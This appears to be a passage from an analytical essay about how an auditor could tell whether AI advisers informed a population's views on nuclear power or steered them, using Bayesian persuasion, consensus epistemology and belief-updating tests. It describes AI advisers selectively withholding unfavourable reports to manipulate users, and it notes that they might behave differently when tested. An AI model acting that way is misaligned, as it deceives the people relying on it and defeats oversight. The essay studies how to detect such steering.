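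0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

which is where it started. He has made no error of reasoning, and he has convicted twice as many people as he would have done on full information.

Because the average is taken over many cases, opinion on any one question can still move a long way, as it did for the 60 defendants for whom the judge's belief in guilt rose from 30% to 50%. To use the average as a check, the auditor would have to pool many questions on which the same adviser had informed people, and she would find nothing wrong. She could detect the bias only by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. A guilty man whom the judge convicted would have had a 43% chance of conviction if he had been innocent, compared with no chance after a perfect investigation.

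*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general result behind the example. When people know how their evidence arises, their average belief afterwards must equal their belief beforehand, and any spread of beliefs with that average can come from some source of evidence. An ordinary forensic test that happened to incriminate three innocent people in seven would therefore leave the judge with the same beliefs, in the same proportions, as the prosecutor's investigation did. No one could tell from those beliefs alone whether the evidence came from the test or from an investigation the prosecutor chose for its errors.

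The model assumes that the judge knows how the investigation reports its findings and can rely on it to report that way. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework as covering only fully credible sources, meaning those bound to the way of reporting they have announced. Few users of an AI adviser know how it selects what to tell them. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation incriminated only the guilty, he would be certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100, and his average belief in guilt would double from 30% to 60%. An auditor with data on enough questions could notice that increase.

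### How little a change in beliefs rules out

*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that such a jump in the average usually doesn't prove that people have stopped reasoning properly. People who follow Bayes' rule but may be mistaken about how their evidence arises can undergo a given change in belief if their prior contains "a grain of the average posterior", meaning that the prior is a weighted mixture of their average belief afterwards and some other belief. When there are finitely many possibilities and people started out giving each of them some probability, every change meets this condition.

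Suppose the average probability that people give to cheap reactors rises from 50% to 80%. The starting belief can be written as

0.5 = 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0

This corresponds to people who had expected a 62.5% chance of hearing the kind of news they did hear and a 37.5% chance of hearing news that ruled out cheap reactors altogether. When they heard the first kind, they moved to 80%, as Bayes' rule required. If the average had instead risen to 99%, chances of about 50.5% and 49.5% would have explained it just as well.

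In an earlier paper, *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021), Molavi imagined an analyst who observes the beliefs of a very large group without error. Everyone in the group starts with the same belief, receives independent signals and uses the same rule to interpret them. Even with these advantages, if there are finitely many possibilities, she can reject Bayesian updating only if people come to believe something to which they had given zero probability. When the possibilities lie on an unbounded scale, she can sometimes reject it in other cases too. For example, if people estimating the cost of a reactor come to consider extreme costs much more likely than they did before, no mistaken idea about the evidence can explain the change.

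Molavi's result concerns only whether people follow Bayes' rule, and a steered population may follow it perfectly, like the judge. The result also allows people to have any expectations, however strange. If the auditor can assume that those expectations were correct, the stricter rule applies again and the average has to stay where it was. Tests that compare how far beliefs moved with how much certainty people gained depend on such an assumption.

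Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, object to explanations that allow people any mistaken idea about their evidence, and ask for a plausible account of the mistake. Their own account is that people suspect the source may not be what it appears to be. Suppose a judge sees the result of what appears to be a perfect investigation, but thinks there is an even chance that somebody decided the result by tossing a coin. An incriminating result then raises his estimate of the probability that the defendant is guilty from 30% to 56%, whereas it would rise to 100% if he fully trusted the investigation. Two people can therefore respond rationally but very differently to the same message because one trusts the source more. If heavy users of an adviser change their opinions more than light users who saw the same answers, this doesn't show that the heavy users are reasoning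 worse.

### The symmetry argument

The network model described earlier illustrates the sceptics' point simply. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of his starting opinion, his neighbours' opinions and the adviser's pull point. Imagine two countries with identical populations, each with an adviser whose pull point is 0.8. In the first, the pull point is 0.8 because reactors came in on budget, and it would have been 0.2 if they had run late. In the second, it would have been 0.8 in either case. With the earlier values for λ and m, average opinion rises from 0.50 to about 0.595 in both countries, and each person holds the same opinion as his counterpart in every round. The equation has no term for whether the pull point is true or what determined it, so all four signs match exactly.

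So once the pull point is given, every statistic the auditor can compute from the opinions has a likelihood ratio of 1 between a biased and a faithful adviser. The surveys can help her estimate the pull point, but she needs other information to judge where each kind of adviser would have put it. Suppose a biased adviser is equally likely to favour either side. If she knows nothing about reactors and thinks the same is true of a faithful adviser, a pull toward nuclear power doesn't help her distinguish the two. If independent engineers have found that the reactors ran late and over budget, she might give a faithful adviser only a 5% chance of pulling that way. The ratio is then 0.5/0.05, or 10, which is useful evidence of bias but comes mostly from the engineers' findings.

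One might reply that people who learn don't follow this equation. In the merging example, good news raised everyone's confidence, even among the already confident, whereas a pull point of 0.8 lowers the confidence of anyone who starts above it. So if enthusiasts at 0.95 became less confident while everyone else became more confident, the auditor could infer that people were averaging their views with the adviser's rather than adding up evidence.

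She still couldn't infer that they were being steered. An honest adviser who tells everyone the claim is about 80% likely will also make the enthusiasts less confident, and a biased one who passes on only good news will make them more confident. The pattern distinguishes between two ways of influencing people, but an honest or a biased adviser could use either.

### Which results survive better data

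The sceptics are right about surveys and usage totals alone, but an auditor may be able to get better evidence. If the companies let her decide by lottery who can use the adviser, Shalizi and Thomas's difficulty largely goes away. A lottery doesn't depend on anyone's taste for technology, so hidden traits can't explain a systematic difference between winners and losers. If the winners' friends also change their minds more than the losers' friends do, the difference is due to influence.

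She can also solve the reflection problem by running the lottery on two scales. In some towns, she gives the adviser to a few scattered people, who move three points further than their neighbours. This difference is the direct push, c, because too few people have changed to shift the town's average much. In other towns, she gives the adviser to everyone, and the average rises by 30 points. That is ten times the direct push, so 1/(1 − b) is 10 and b is 0.9.

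But a good physics teacher would produce the same results in both experiments. The lottery measures how far the adviser moved people, not whether it did so by informing them. Winners may agree with one another sooner because they got the evidence sooner, as in the merging example. If a lottery decided which judges saw the prosecutor's investigation, it would show that the investigation leads to convictions, but it would show the same for an honest forensic test with the same error rate. Molavi's result and the symmetry argument are unaffected, since both assume that something moved people and concern what their beliefs can reveal about it.

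Independent knowledge of the adviser's lean also helps, but less than one might expect. The audits described earlier could tell her that the pull point is 0.8, but the symmetry argument still holds because a faithful adviser's pull point might also be 0.8. She needs to know where the pull point would have been with different evidence, and the audits didn't vary the evidence.

She could do that herself, because she can often rerun the adviser even though she can't rerun the country's two years. She could give one copy a file of reports on reactors that came in on budget and another an equally strong file on reactors that ran late, then ask both the questions that people usually ask. If both argue for nuclear power with equal conviction, the symmetry no longer holds. She could also count how many of the good and bad reports each copy passes on, which would expose the kind of selection that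 produced the false surplus of six. Once she knows how the adviser selects its evidence, she can work out what someone who understood this would conclude, so she no longer has to allow for every strange expectation that Molavi's result permits.

This test also has weaknesses. An adviser might follow a file it has just read but ignore evidence from its training, or it might behave differently when tested. The test doesn't measure whether the adviser changed anyone's mind, so she would need the lottery as well. Questions of value have no construction costs for her to alter, but she could plant a serious flaw in the main argument for the adviser's usual position and see whether the adviser detects it.

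## The case for judging agreement by what best explains it

Testing copies of the adviser on different files would show the auditor how it responds to evidence. She would still have to decide whether the agreement of four in five people gives her any reason to think nuclear power is a good idea. Some philosophers treat such agreement as a fact that needs explaining. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), compares this with hearing squeaks in the kitchen, finding the cheese chewed and seeing a hole under the cupboard. You conclude that there is a mouse because a mouse explains these things better than anything else you can think of. Miller argues that agreement is likewise evidence for a view when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement.

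Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Miller had in mind scientists and the outsiders who must decide whether to defer to them, but the auditor can ask the same question about agreement within a country. If something other than knowledge explains the agreement better, the number of people who hold the view adds no support for it, though the view may still be true and some supporters may have excellent reasons for it.

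### What else could explain agreement

One rival explanation is luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped watch may be right, but he would have believed the same thing an hour later. Similarly, if people favor nuclear power because of an adviser who would have recommended it whatever the reactors cost, they are right only by luck if it turns out to be a good choice.

Miller calls another rival explanation "epistemic misfortune". People reason as well as they can, but something systematically misleads them and they have little chance of finding out. The available evidence may support the wrong conclusion, everyone may share a prejudice, or different prejudices may lead different people to the same mistake. In the earlier example, the adviser that held back unfavourable reports put its users in this situation.

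People may also agree in public for reasons unrelated to whether the view is true. Miller takes his example from John Beatty, who studied a 1956 report on the biological effects of atomic radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed widely about how much radiation was safe, but they hid this because they feared physicists would otherwise claim radiation safety for themselves and believed the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. Miller says such agreement isn't based on knowledge because people would probably have reached it whether or not the view was true. This is close to the counterfactual test for steering. The auditor can look for this kind of agreement by asking some people a question anonymously and others the same question on the record, then comparing their answers.

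### Tucker's large and mixed group

In 2003, Aviezer Tucker had proposed a simpler way to exclude rival explanations. As Miller describes it, the agreement must be free of coercion, unlike that of Soviet biologists, who risked the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories. The group must also be large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no part of it shares an interest, ideology or other trait that could explain its agreement. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If the patients who recovered have nothing in common except the drug, the drug probably cured them. Likewise, if people who agree have nothing else in common, knowledge probably explains their agreement.

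Tucker (2004), in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, applied the same test to historians. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes Tucker's passage on group size. Four scientists who agree may be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure, so their agreement might reflect only her opinion. Tucker thinks that hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions are usually enough to rule this out.

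Miller takes the 2003 paper to mean that a single dissenting expert prevents a consensus. He objects that a few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet there is plainly a consensus that it does. Tucker's book seems less strict, since it allows dissent if the dissenters are alike enough for a shared bias to explain their view. Creationists, for example, are almost all American Protestants, whereas people who accept evolution include believers of many faiths as well as the non-religious.

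The two also disagree about coincidence. Following the philosopher Miriam Solomon, Miller argues that unrelated biases can easily favour the same view. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, when bacteria were mostly to blame. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had an interest in selling antacids for a chronic illness. Nobody had to coordinate these influences. Miller also calculates that if each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a view for whatever reason, the chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%.

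Tucker replied in 2014 that many different biases are unlikely to all produce the same opinion. He thinks a single type of cause makes a consensus more likely, whether expertise or "an overwhelming bias". A widely used adviser could be such a cause, because its bias can reach millions of people who have nothing else in common. The auditor therefore has reason to worry even if Tucker is right that different biases are unlikely to coincide.

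Miller also thinks that Tucker measures the wrong thing. He argues that social diversity matters mainly because different people tend to rely on different evidence, which they don't always do. He therefore proposes to check directly whether their evidence differs and whether they share standards for judging it, and he keeps social diversity as a separate condition. All his conditions are matters of degree.

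### Whether people agree about the same thing

In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo produced a consensus document on population policy. According to one study that Miller cites, governments could sign it partly because terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" were open to several interpretations. People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on a claim, so Miller's first condition, social calibration, requires them to share basic assumptions, key terms and standards of evidence, though they needn't agree about everything behind these. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, so their consensus covers its predictions.

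This is a problem for anyone who relies on surveys. The sociologist Steve Fuller uses a poll of random people as his standard example of accidental agreement, since pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way, and a new wording can change the result. The auditor can reduce the problem by giving different wordings to random parts of her sample and asking what would change people's minds. Suppose 80% say the country should "make more use of nuclear power" but only 45% want it to build another reactor at the expected price. Then the 80% agree on little more than the general statement.

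An adviser can interfere with this check in two ways. If it explains the policy differently to each user, millions of people may endorse the same sentence while meaning different things. More awkwardly, it may teach everyone the same terms and standards. If it has taught the whole country to judge power stations by their carbon emissions and ignore their waste, the population will look very well calibrated. *Convergence arguments in the philosophy of science* (2026) quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's warning that scientists who share background assumptions are unlikely to notice how these affect their conclusions, and even less likely to criticise them.

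### Whether people have different grounds

If a thousand disciples repeat what their guru says, they add nothing to his credibility. The philosopher Alvin Goldman concludes that a second person's agreement supports a claim only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, which requires them to have formed their view at least partly independently. Miller finds this too strict about individuals, because people who discuss a question and divide the work often do better than people who work alone. He asks instead whether the lines of evidence are independent. A pattern that appears under several types of microscope is unlikely to be caused by a fault in one of them. Similarly, toxicologists who test a chemical on animals and epidemiologists who compare patients are unlikely to make the same error.

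His second condition is therefore that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the view and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. He says only "seem" because experts have several reputable ways of combining evidence, which can give different results.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews established ways to measure agreement in a literature. Naomi Oreskes read and classified abstracts on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used an algorithm to look for clusters in citations, assuming that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with. Critics found different clusters when they separated approving citations from disapproving ones.

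Grounds are harder to count, but the auditor could ask supporters for their main reason, sort the answers into categories and calculate how often two randomly chosen supporters would fall into different categories. If 40% give one reason, 30% a second, 20% a third and 10% a fourth, the chance that two supporters match is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so they differ 70% of the time. If 85% give one reason and 5% give each of the other three, they differ only 27% of the time. By itself, the first pattern looks more like agreement based on several lines of evidence.

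But an adviser can easily supply one person with an argument about cost, another with one about climate and a third with one about jobs. Suppose people cite five grounds, and each has a 90% chance of looking favourable if nuclear power is a good choice and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the five are independent, finding all of them favourable multiplies the odds that it is a good choice by (0.9/0.3)⁵, or 243. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one adviser supplied all five and would have found five favourable grounds whatever the facts were. The multiplier is then

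(0.9 × 0.9⁵ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1)

or about 6. Ten or fifty more grounds could never raise it above 10, because the suspicion about the source applies to all of them.

The auditor should therefore count sources as well as reasons. The arbitrary details discussed earlier would help her spot shared sources. If the cost argument and the climate argument both came with the same odd phrases or the same wrong figure, she would treat them as a single ground until she had checked each one separately.

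### Whether people with opposed interests agree

To show why varied evidence isn't enough, Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Studies of patients find no link, chemists report that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies share no obvious flaw. Then you discover that tobacco companies funded all of this research. The evidence looks as varied as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement.

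For this reason, his third condition is that the people who agree are socially diverse. Here they should include publicly funded scientists as well as privately funded ones, and smokers as well as non-smokers. Diversity also protects against influences that nobody has thought of, much as a randomised trial balances unknown differences between patients. Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is necessary. He thinks it helps a group consider all the evidence, but that strict methods for assessing the evidence can do the rest, and that too much diversity may make it harder to constrain people's judgements.

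Researchers can measure this kind of diversity from public records. *Justifiable Appeal to Consensus; Take 2* (Godfrey, 2025) describes Michael Alter's survey of 735 English-language books on the resurrection of Jesus, of which 680 defend it. Alter's counts for these 680 are 204 for ministers, 146 for priests, 249 for people linked to seminaries and only 70 for laypeople. He concludes that the apparent scholarly consensus reflects who writes the books. For nuclear power, the auditor would compare support among people who gain from new reactors with support among people who lose. If each group is half the population, 80% support overall might mean 82% among those who gain and 78% among those who lose, or 98% and 62%. Self-interest could explain much more of the second majority than of the first.

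Neither figure shows that people reached their views independently of the adviser. Gas workers and reactor builders have opposed interests, but they may use the same chatbot. In Tucker's comparison with an experiment, this would be like finding that all the patients who recovered had also taken a second drug. The auditor would therefore need to find the same agreement among people with different advisers or none. Even different brands may not be enough, because models from different companies had similar biases in Tsirtsis and colleagues' tests.

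The historian Richard Carrier rejects the whole approach in a comment on Godfrey's article. He argues that interested parties can capture social proxies of this kind, and that one should instead examine the evidence and reasoning behind a consensus. His objection holds for advisers, since a system that gives each group an argument suited to it will produce agreement among different kinds of people for different reasons, even if nobody designed it to pass a test. But the auditor can't judge every question on its merits. She can use the measures to discount explanations such as money, ideology and fear, but she needs to test the adviser to tell whether the agreement comes from knowledge or from the adviser people share.

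### How people judge agreement

Few people perform any of these checks. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, asked whether it is reasonable to infer that people are accurate and competent just because they agree. In their simulations it usually was, if people answered independently and had no common bias. Less competent people make larger errors, which scatter their answers, so a tight cluster suggests small errors. Agreement was always stronger evidence of accuracy than of competence, because incompetent people are sometimes right by chance. This reasoning fails if people share a bias, because when everyone's estimate is 200 too high, the answers cluster just as tightly around the wrong number.

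They then ran six experiments with a total of 1,197 people in the UK. In the first, people saw numerical estimates from players of an unknown game and had no information about the players' ability. Participants rated the players' competence at 4.75 out of 7 when the estimates were close together and 3.52 when they were far apart.

Another experiment used stock predictions. When the three experts had no stake in the stock, close agreement raised participants' ratings of the experts' accuracy by 1.88 points. Other participants read that all three experts had invested in the stock and would benefit if people expected a particular future price, which was the average of their predictions. Agreement was then weak evidence of accuracy, but it still raised the ratings by 0.89 points. Participants noticed the shared incentive but discounted the agreement by only about half.

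Participants didn't discount agreement that followed a discussion. They were slightly more confident when the players had talked at length before answering (4.03) than when the players had answered independently (3.78). Pfänder and colleagues note that this may be sensible, since groups often do better after discussion, but they also cite earlier studies in which people overlooked dependence between sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims after reading mock social-media posts. Some sets of posts disagreed, some agreed independently, and some agreed because they used shared sources. Almost all participants moved toward the consensus.

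Pfänder and colleagues didn't test agreement that comes from a common AI adviser. But if people treat it as they treated the investors' agreement, a majority created by steering will persuade others, including people who never use the adviser. As these people join, the majority would look more diverse.

### What counts as learning about values

Miller's method assumes that there is a fact to know. There are facts about what reactors cost, but people also disagree about how much risk it is acceptable to impose on future generations, and it is less clear that this question has a factual answer.

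Moral realists think that people learn when they come to hold the correct moral view because of the considerations that make it correct, and that broad agreement can be evidence that this has happened. MacAskill's hope that a long reflection would converge on the right view depends on something like this. Realists still have to rule out other explanations for the agreement. Miller notes that the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most fundamental doctrines but all reject homosexuality. He calls this agreement accidental and gives it no weight as evidence, although it spans groups with very different beliefs.

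Moral sceptics reply that knowledge is never the best explanation of moral agreement. If reactors had cost more, the accounts would have shown it, but no known instrument would have given a different reading if cruelty were permissible. Even if there are no moral facts, natural sympathy, similar upbringing and the advantages of cooperation may explain why people agree. Realists can answer that nobody measures anything in mathematics either, yet the best explanation of agreement there is that people have followed the proofs. A weakness of this answer is that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, while moral philosophers have no similarly agreed standard. Galen, the Roman physician, observed that philosophers did not agree as mathematicians do, and concluded that they lacked knowledge.

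Other philosophers define learning by how people reach a view. Helen Longino, writing about science, requires public venues for criticism, a community that responds to it, shared public standards, and equal authority except where ability or relevant expertise differs. Jürgen Habermas describes an ideal discussion in which fully rational people reach agreement through free argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, Richard Rorty went further and replaced accurate representation with the "social justification of belief". Applied to values, these accounts would let a population learn about its duties to future generations without assuming that any moral fact settles the matter.

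Goldman objects that a generous reading of Longino's conditions might admit creationists who have their own peer-reviewed journals, while a strict reading might exclude biologists who ignore creationists. Habermas cites studies of real discussions in which groups converged on the truth, but Cass Sunstein and Solomon cite others in which discussion made groups more extreme.

The moral sceptic can add that two populations might follow the same good procedure and reach opposite conclusions. In Paul Thagard and Fred Kroon's model of how people influence one another's emotions, the outcome can depend on whether Charlie talks to Alice or Bob first. So an adviser that chose which argument people heard first might decide the result even if all of Longino's conditions were met. A defender of the procedure could give the same arguments to many groups in different random orders, and trust only the conclusions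 that most groups reach regardless of order.

Applying the counterfactual test to values doesn't require answering the moral sceptic, because the test there is only whether people respond to the quality of the arguments. A sceptic can accept that they do and still deny that this brings anyone closer to a moral truth.

Suppose 40% of those who think the risk to future generations is acceptable give the same main argument, and a critic then finds a serious flaw in it. If they held the view because of that argument, some of them should become less sure. If they all switch to a new argument within a month and support stays at 80%, the old argument probably wasn't why they held the view. They may have had other good reasons all along. The auditor can check her earlier surveys to see whether anyone gave the new argument before the adviser began to suggest it.

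## Does fast convergence point to steering?

The first sign on the auditor's list is speed. Support for nuclear power had stayed near 50% for a generation, then rose by 30 points in the two years when people began consulting advisers. A shared adviser can speed up agreement just as much when it is honest as when it is biased, and many other things can speed it up too. The auditor can learn more from the speed if she compares it with how quickly evidence was arriving.

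### Why a shared adviser speeds agreement

People in a network take time to settle because the neighbours they listen to are still changing their minds. An adviser's pull point is fixed, so the more weight people give it, the less they have to wait for one another to settle.

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove how fast this happens in their model of AI-edited posts. Take the largest gap between anyone's current opinion and the opinion he will end up with. After t rounds of discussion, that gap is at most

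(m(1 − λ))ᵗ × the starting gap

where λ is people's stubbornness and 1 − m is the strength of the edits. If people differ in stubbornness, λ is that of the least stubborn person. With λ at 0.3 and no adviser, m is 1 and the gap shrinks by at least 30% per round, so it falls below 1% of its starting size within 13 rounds. With m at 0.8, it shrinks by at least 44% per round and gets there within 8.

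These figures describe how soon opinions stop changing. They don't show that people end up agreeing, since everyone in the model always gives some weight to their starting opinion. The guarantee also covers only simple, linear edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated edits fitted to a real model's behaviour, some users' opinions could keep changing indefinitely, although the average settled.

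The pull point doesn't appear in the formula, so an adviser that would have argued the other side given different evidence speeds up convergence exactly as much as one that wouldn't. Weak edits also make little difference to speed. If each edit moves an opinion only 2% of the way to the pull point, the bound still takes 13 rounds to fall below 1%. Speed is therefore a poor way to detect slight leans, which are the hardest to notice in single conversations.

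### Other reasons for speed

A decisive public event can change minds faster than any of this. In the earlier merging example, the doubters went from 20% to 94% after six more favourable reports than unfavourable ones. A single event that was 64 times as likely if reactors can be built cheaply as if they can't would have had the same effect in a day. Events can also turn people against nuclear power. Support for it fell in many countries within weeks of the Fukushima accident in 2011.

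Better communication also speeds agreement. The model measures time in rounds, and a round lasts as long as people take to hear from one another. If a round lasts a month, the 13 rounds needed without an adviser take 13 months, and the 8 needed with one take 8 months. But if people start talking every two weeks, they reach agreement without an adviser in only six months.

People may also agree quickly because they copy one another. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can happen among rational people, and called it an information cascade. Suppose people decide in turn whether to back nuclear power. Each person has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see earlier people's choices but not their hints. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

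The first person follows his hint. If the second makes the same choice, the third should join them even if his own hint points the other way, because their two choices outweigh it. His choice then reveals nothing about his hint, so the fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 1 in 1,800.

With hints of this quality, the cascade settles on the wrong side 29% of the time. A million people are then only 2.5 times as likely to back nuclear power if it is a good choice as if it isn't. A single hint is already twice as likely to favor nuclear power if it is a good choice, so the million choices are only slightly stronger evidence than one person's private information.

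Cascades break easily, because one unfavourable public report, no more reliable than anyone's hint, would be enough to make the next person follow his own hint again. The auditor could therefore check whether support survives modest bad news. If it collapses, people were probably copying one another. If it holds, they may have had much better evidence, or an adviser may have kept pulling them back, so this check doesn't distinguish learning from steering.

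### Same-sex marriage in the United States

American opinion on same-sex marriage shows how fast a settled majority can reverse without AI advisers. In Gallup's polls, 27% of Americans thought same-sex marriages should be legally valid in 1996, and 71% did in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. The fastest sustained rise was from 40% in 2009 to 60% in 2015, or about 3.3 points a year. The hypothetical rise in support for nuclear power, at 15 points a year, is about four and a half times as fast.

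Part of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from younger, more supportive generations replacing older ones. But the sociologist Dawn Baunach found in survey data from 1988 to 2010 that most of it came from people changing their minds. In a 2013 Pew survey, about a third of those who had come to support same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay. Other explanations include sympathetic television characters, campaigns that talked about love and commitment rather than legal benefits, and endorsements by politicians.

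The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling legalising same-sex marriage nationwide seems to have had a narrower effect. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck found that it led people to think other Americans were more supportive, but found no change in people's own attitudes.

Some of these routes look like learning. A man who expected gay couples to live very differently from his own family, and changed his mind after getting to know one, was responding to evidence that could have confirmed his expectation. Someone who switched because the majority seemed to be switching learned something about majority opinion but little about marriage. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the 44-point rise came from each route. So even in this thoroughly surveyed case, the speed of the change doesn't show how much of it was learning.

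### Comparing speed with the evidence

Suppose everyone starts at 50% on whether reactors can be built cheaply, and reports are as strong as in the merging example, where each favourable one doubled the odds. Reaching 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, takes a surplus of two favourable reports. If the two years brought four favourable reports and two unfavourable ones, the evidence justified a rise to 80%. If they brought one of each, people should still be at 50%. If they brought sixteen favourable reports and eight unfavourable ones, people should be above 99%, so a rise to 80% was too slow even if it looked suspiciously fast.

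This comparison requires someone independent of the adviser to list the reports and judge how strong each was. Engineers might do this for construction costs, but there may be nothing comparable to count for questions of value.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proposes a test that needs no such list. It is based on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. Someone who swings back and forth without becoming surer is probably overreacting to each piece of news, while someone who becomes very sure with hardly any swings is probably underreacting, or drifting.

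The test uses people's probabilities for a claim that is either true or false, such as "the next reactor will come in on budget". It has three steps:

1. Square each change in a person's probability and add up the squares. This is the movement.
2. Calculate the uncertainty at the start and at the end as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain. The fall from start to end is the uncertainty reduction.
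3. Subtract the uncertainty reduction from the movement. The difference is the excess movement, which should average zero for Bayesians with correct expectations about their evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or 0%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. These cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty she loses, because she always ends up certain.

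The equality holds because a Bayesian expects her next piece of evidence to leave her belief unchanged on average. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should already be more confident today. When her belief moves from p to q in one step, the excess movement is (2p − 1)(p − q). Since the expected value of q is p, the excess averages zero, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

Two people might both go from 50% to 90%. The first does so in a single step, so her movement is 0.4², or 0.16. Her uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. The second gets there in four steps of ten points each. Her uncertainty falls by the same 0.16, but her movement is only 4 × 0.1², or 0.04. By the third step she could have guessed the fourth. An adviser that nudges people the same way every quarter would produce this kind of smooth drift.

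### What the test misses

The jump passes the test, but so would any other jump from 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can never detect errors in a step that starts at 50%. So someone who moved from 50% to 90% because an adviser told her to would also pass.

The drift doesn't prove steering either. Suppose the claim is that a new reactor will run for its first 15 months without a serious fault, and a well-informed observer starts at 50%. Each quarter without a fault raises her probability by ten points, so it reaches 90% after a year, while a fault at any time would drop it to zero. She has a five in nine chance of following exactly the smooth path above. Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average over all possible paths, but the auditor sees only one path.

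She therefore needs many questions. If beliefs on ten unrelated questions all rose from 50% to 90%, Bayesians with correct expectations would produce that result at most about once in 360 tries. Asking a million people about one reactor doesn't help in the same way, because they all heard the same news. Augenblick and Rabin recommend, as a rule of thumb, a total movement of at least 3 across independent series of beliefs. At 0.04 of movement per question, that takes 75 questions.

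She also has to follow the same people over time, but her quarterly surveys draw a new sample each time. Suppose a different 25% of the population hears decisive news each quarter, and their confidence in a claim jumps from 50% to 90%. The national average rises smoothly by ten points a quarter, even though each person's confidence changed in a single jump.

Even with a fixed panel, random errors in people's answers count as movement. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, they add about 2σ² to the movement at every step. For the four-step drift, a σ of about 12 percentage points would add 0.12, raising the movement to 0.16 and hiding the drift completely. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that this noise can make a perfectly rational agent look as if it overreacts. After correcting for it, they found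 that five leading language models still overreacted to new data when choosing biochemical experiments. If advisers also overreact to news about reactors, they may pass some of that overreaction on to their users.

People who haven't been steered also fail the test. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) used a national survey in which 2,459 Americans gave probabilities for their best future wage offer at least twice between 2015 and 2019. Average movement was 518% of average uncertainty reduction. Their simulations suggest that survey error alone is unlikely to explain such a large excess. They also point out that Bayesians fail the test if they start with the wrong expectations. If people assign a 70% probability to something that happens half the time and then learn whether it happened, their average movement is 0.29 and their average uncertainty reduction is only 0.21.

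Experienced forecasters do better, but not perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found that their predictions moved 20% too much. Prices in a large sports-betting market came close to equality once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

Whether people overreact or underreact to news can depend on its strength. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) describes an experiment in which 500 people judged signals of 16 different strengths. They treated very weak signals as twice as strong as they were, and reacted too little to strong ones. Overreaction gave way to underreaction at signals that were right about 64% of the time. Sports-betting and stock-option prices showed the same pattern, moving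 too much long before the outcome and too little near the end.

In the nuclear case, strong, honest news may produce a drift in opinion. Share prices often keep moving in the same direction after a company announces its earnings, perhaps because investors underreact at first. If the public underreacted to excellent news about reactors, opinion could likewise become more favourable quarter after quarter. The auditor would do better to compare the excess movement with that on similar questions before people had advisers, rather than expect none.

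Augenblick and Rabin note that a different test would probably be better at detecting drift toward a known point, such as a pull point the auditor had already measured. But that drift looks the same whether the adviser is honest or biased, as the earlier example of two countries with identical opinions showed.

Some steering passes the test. In the Bayesian persuasion example, the prosecutor's investigation moved the judge's belief from 30% to 50% in six cases out of ten and to 0% in the other four. The judge's average movement was 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which equals the fall in his average uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.15.

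The auditor also can't apply the test to the headline figure of 80% support, because that figure is a share of the population and the test requires each person's probability for a definite claim. She can apply it to beliefs about whether the next reactor will come in on budget, but not to views on whether cheap electricity is worth the risk to future generations.

### When the adviser learns from its users

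So far the adviser has had a fixed pull point. Real advisers also learn from what people write, which increasingly reflects what advisers told them. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this loop and ask whether the resulting agreement makes good use of what people originally knew.

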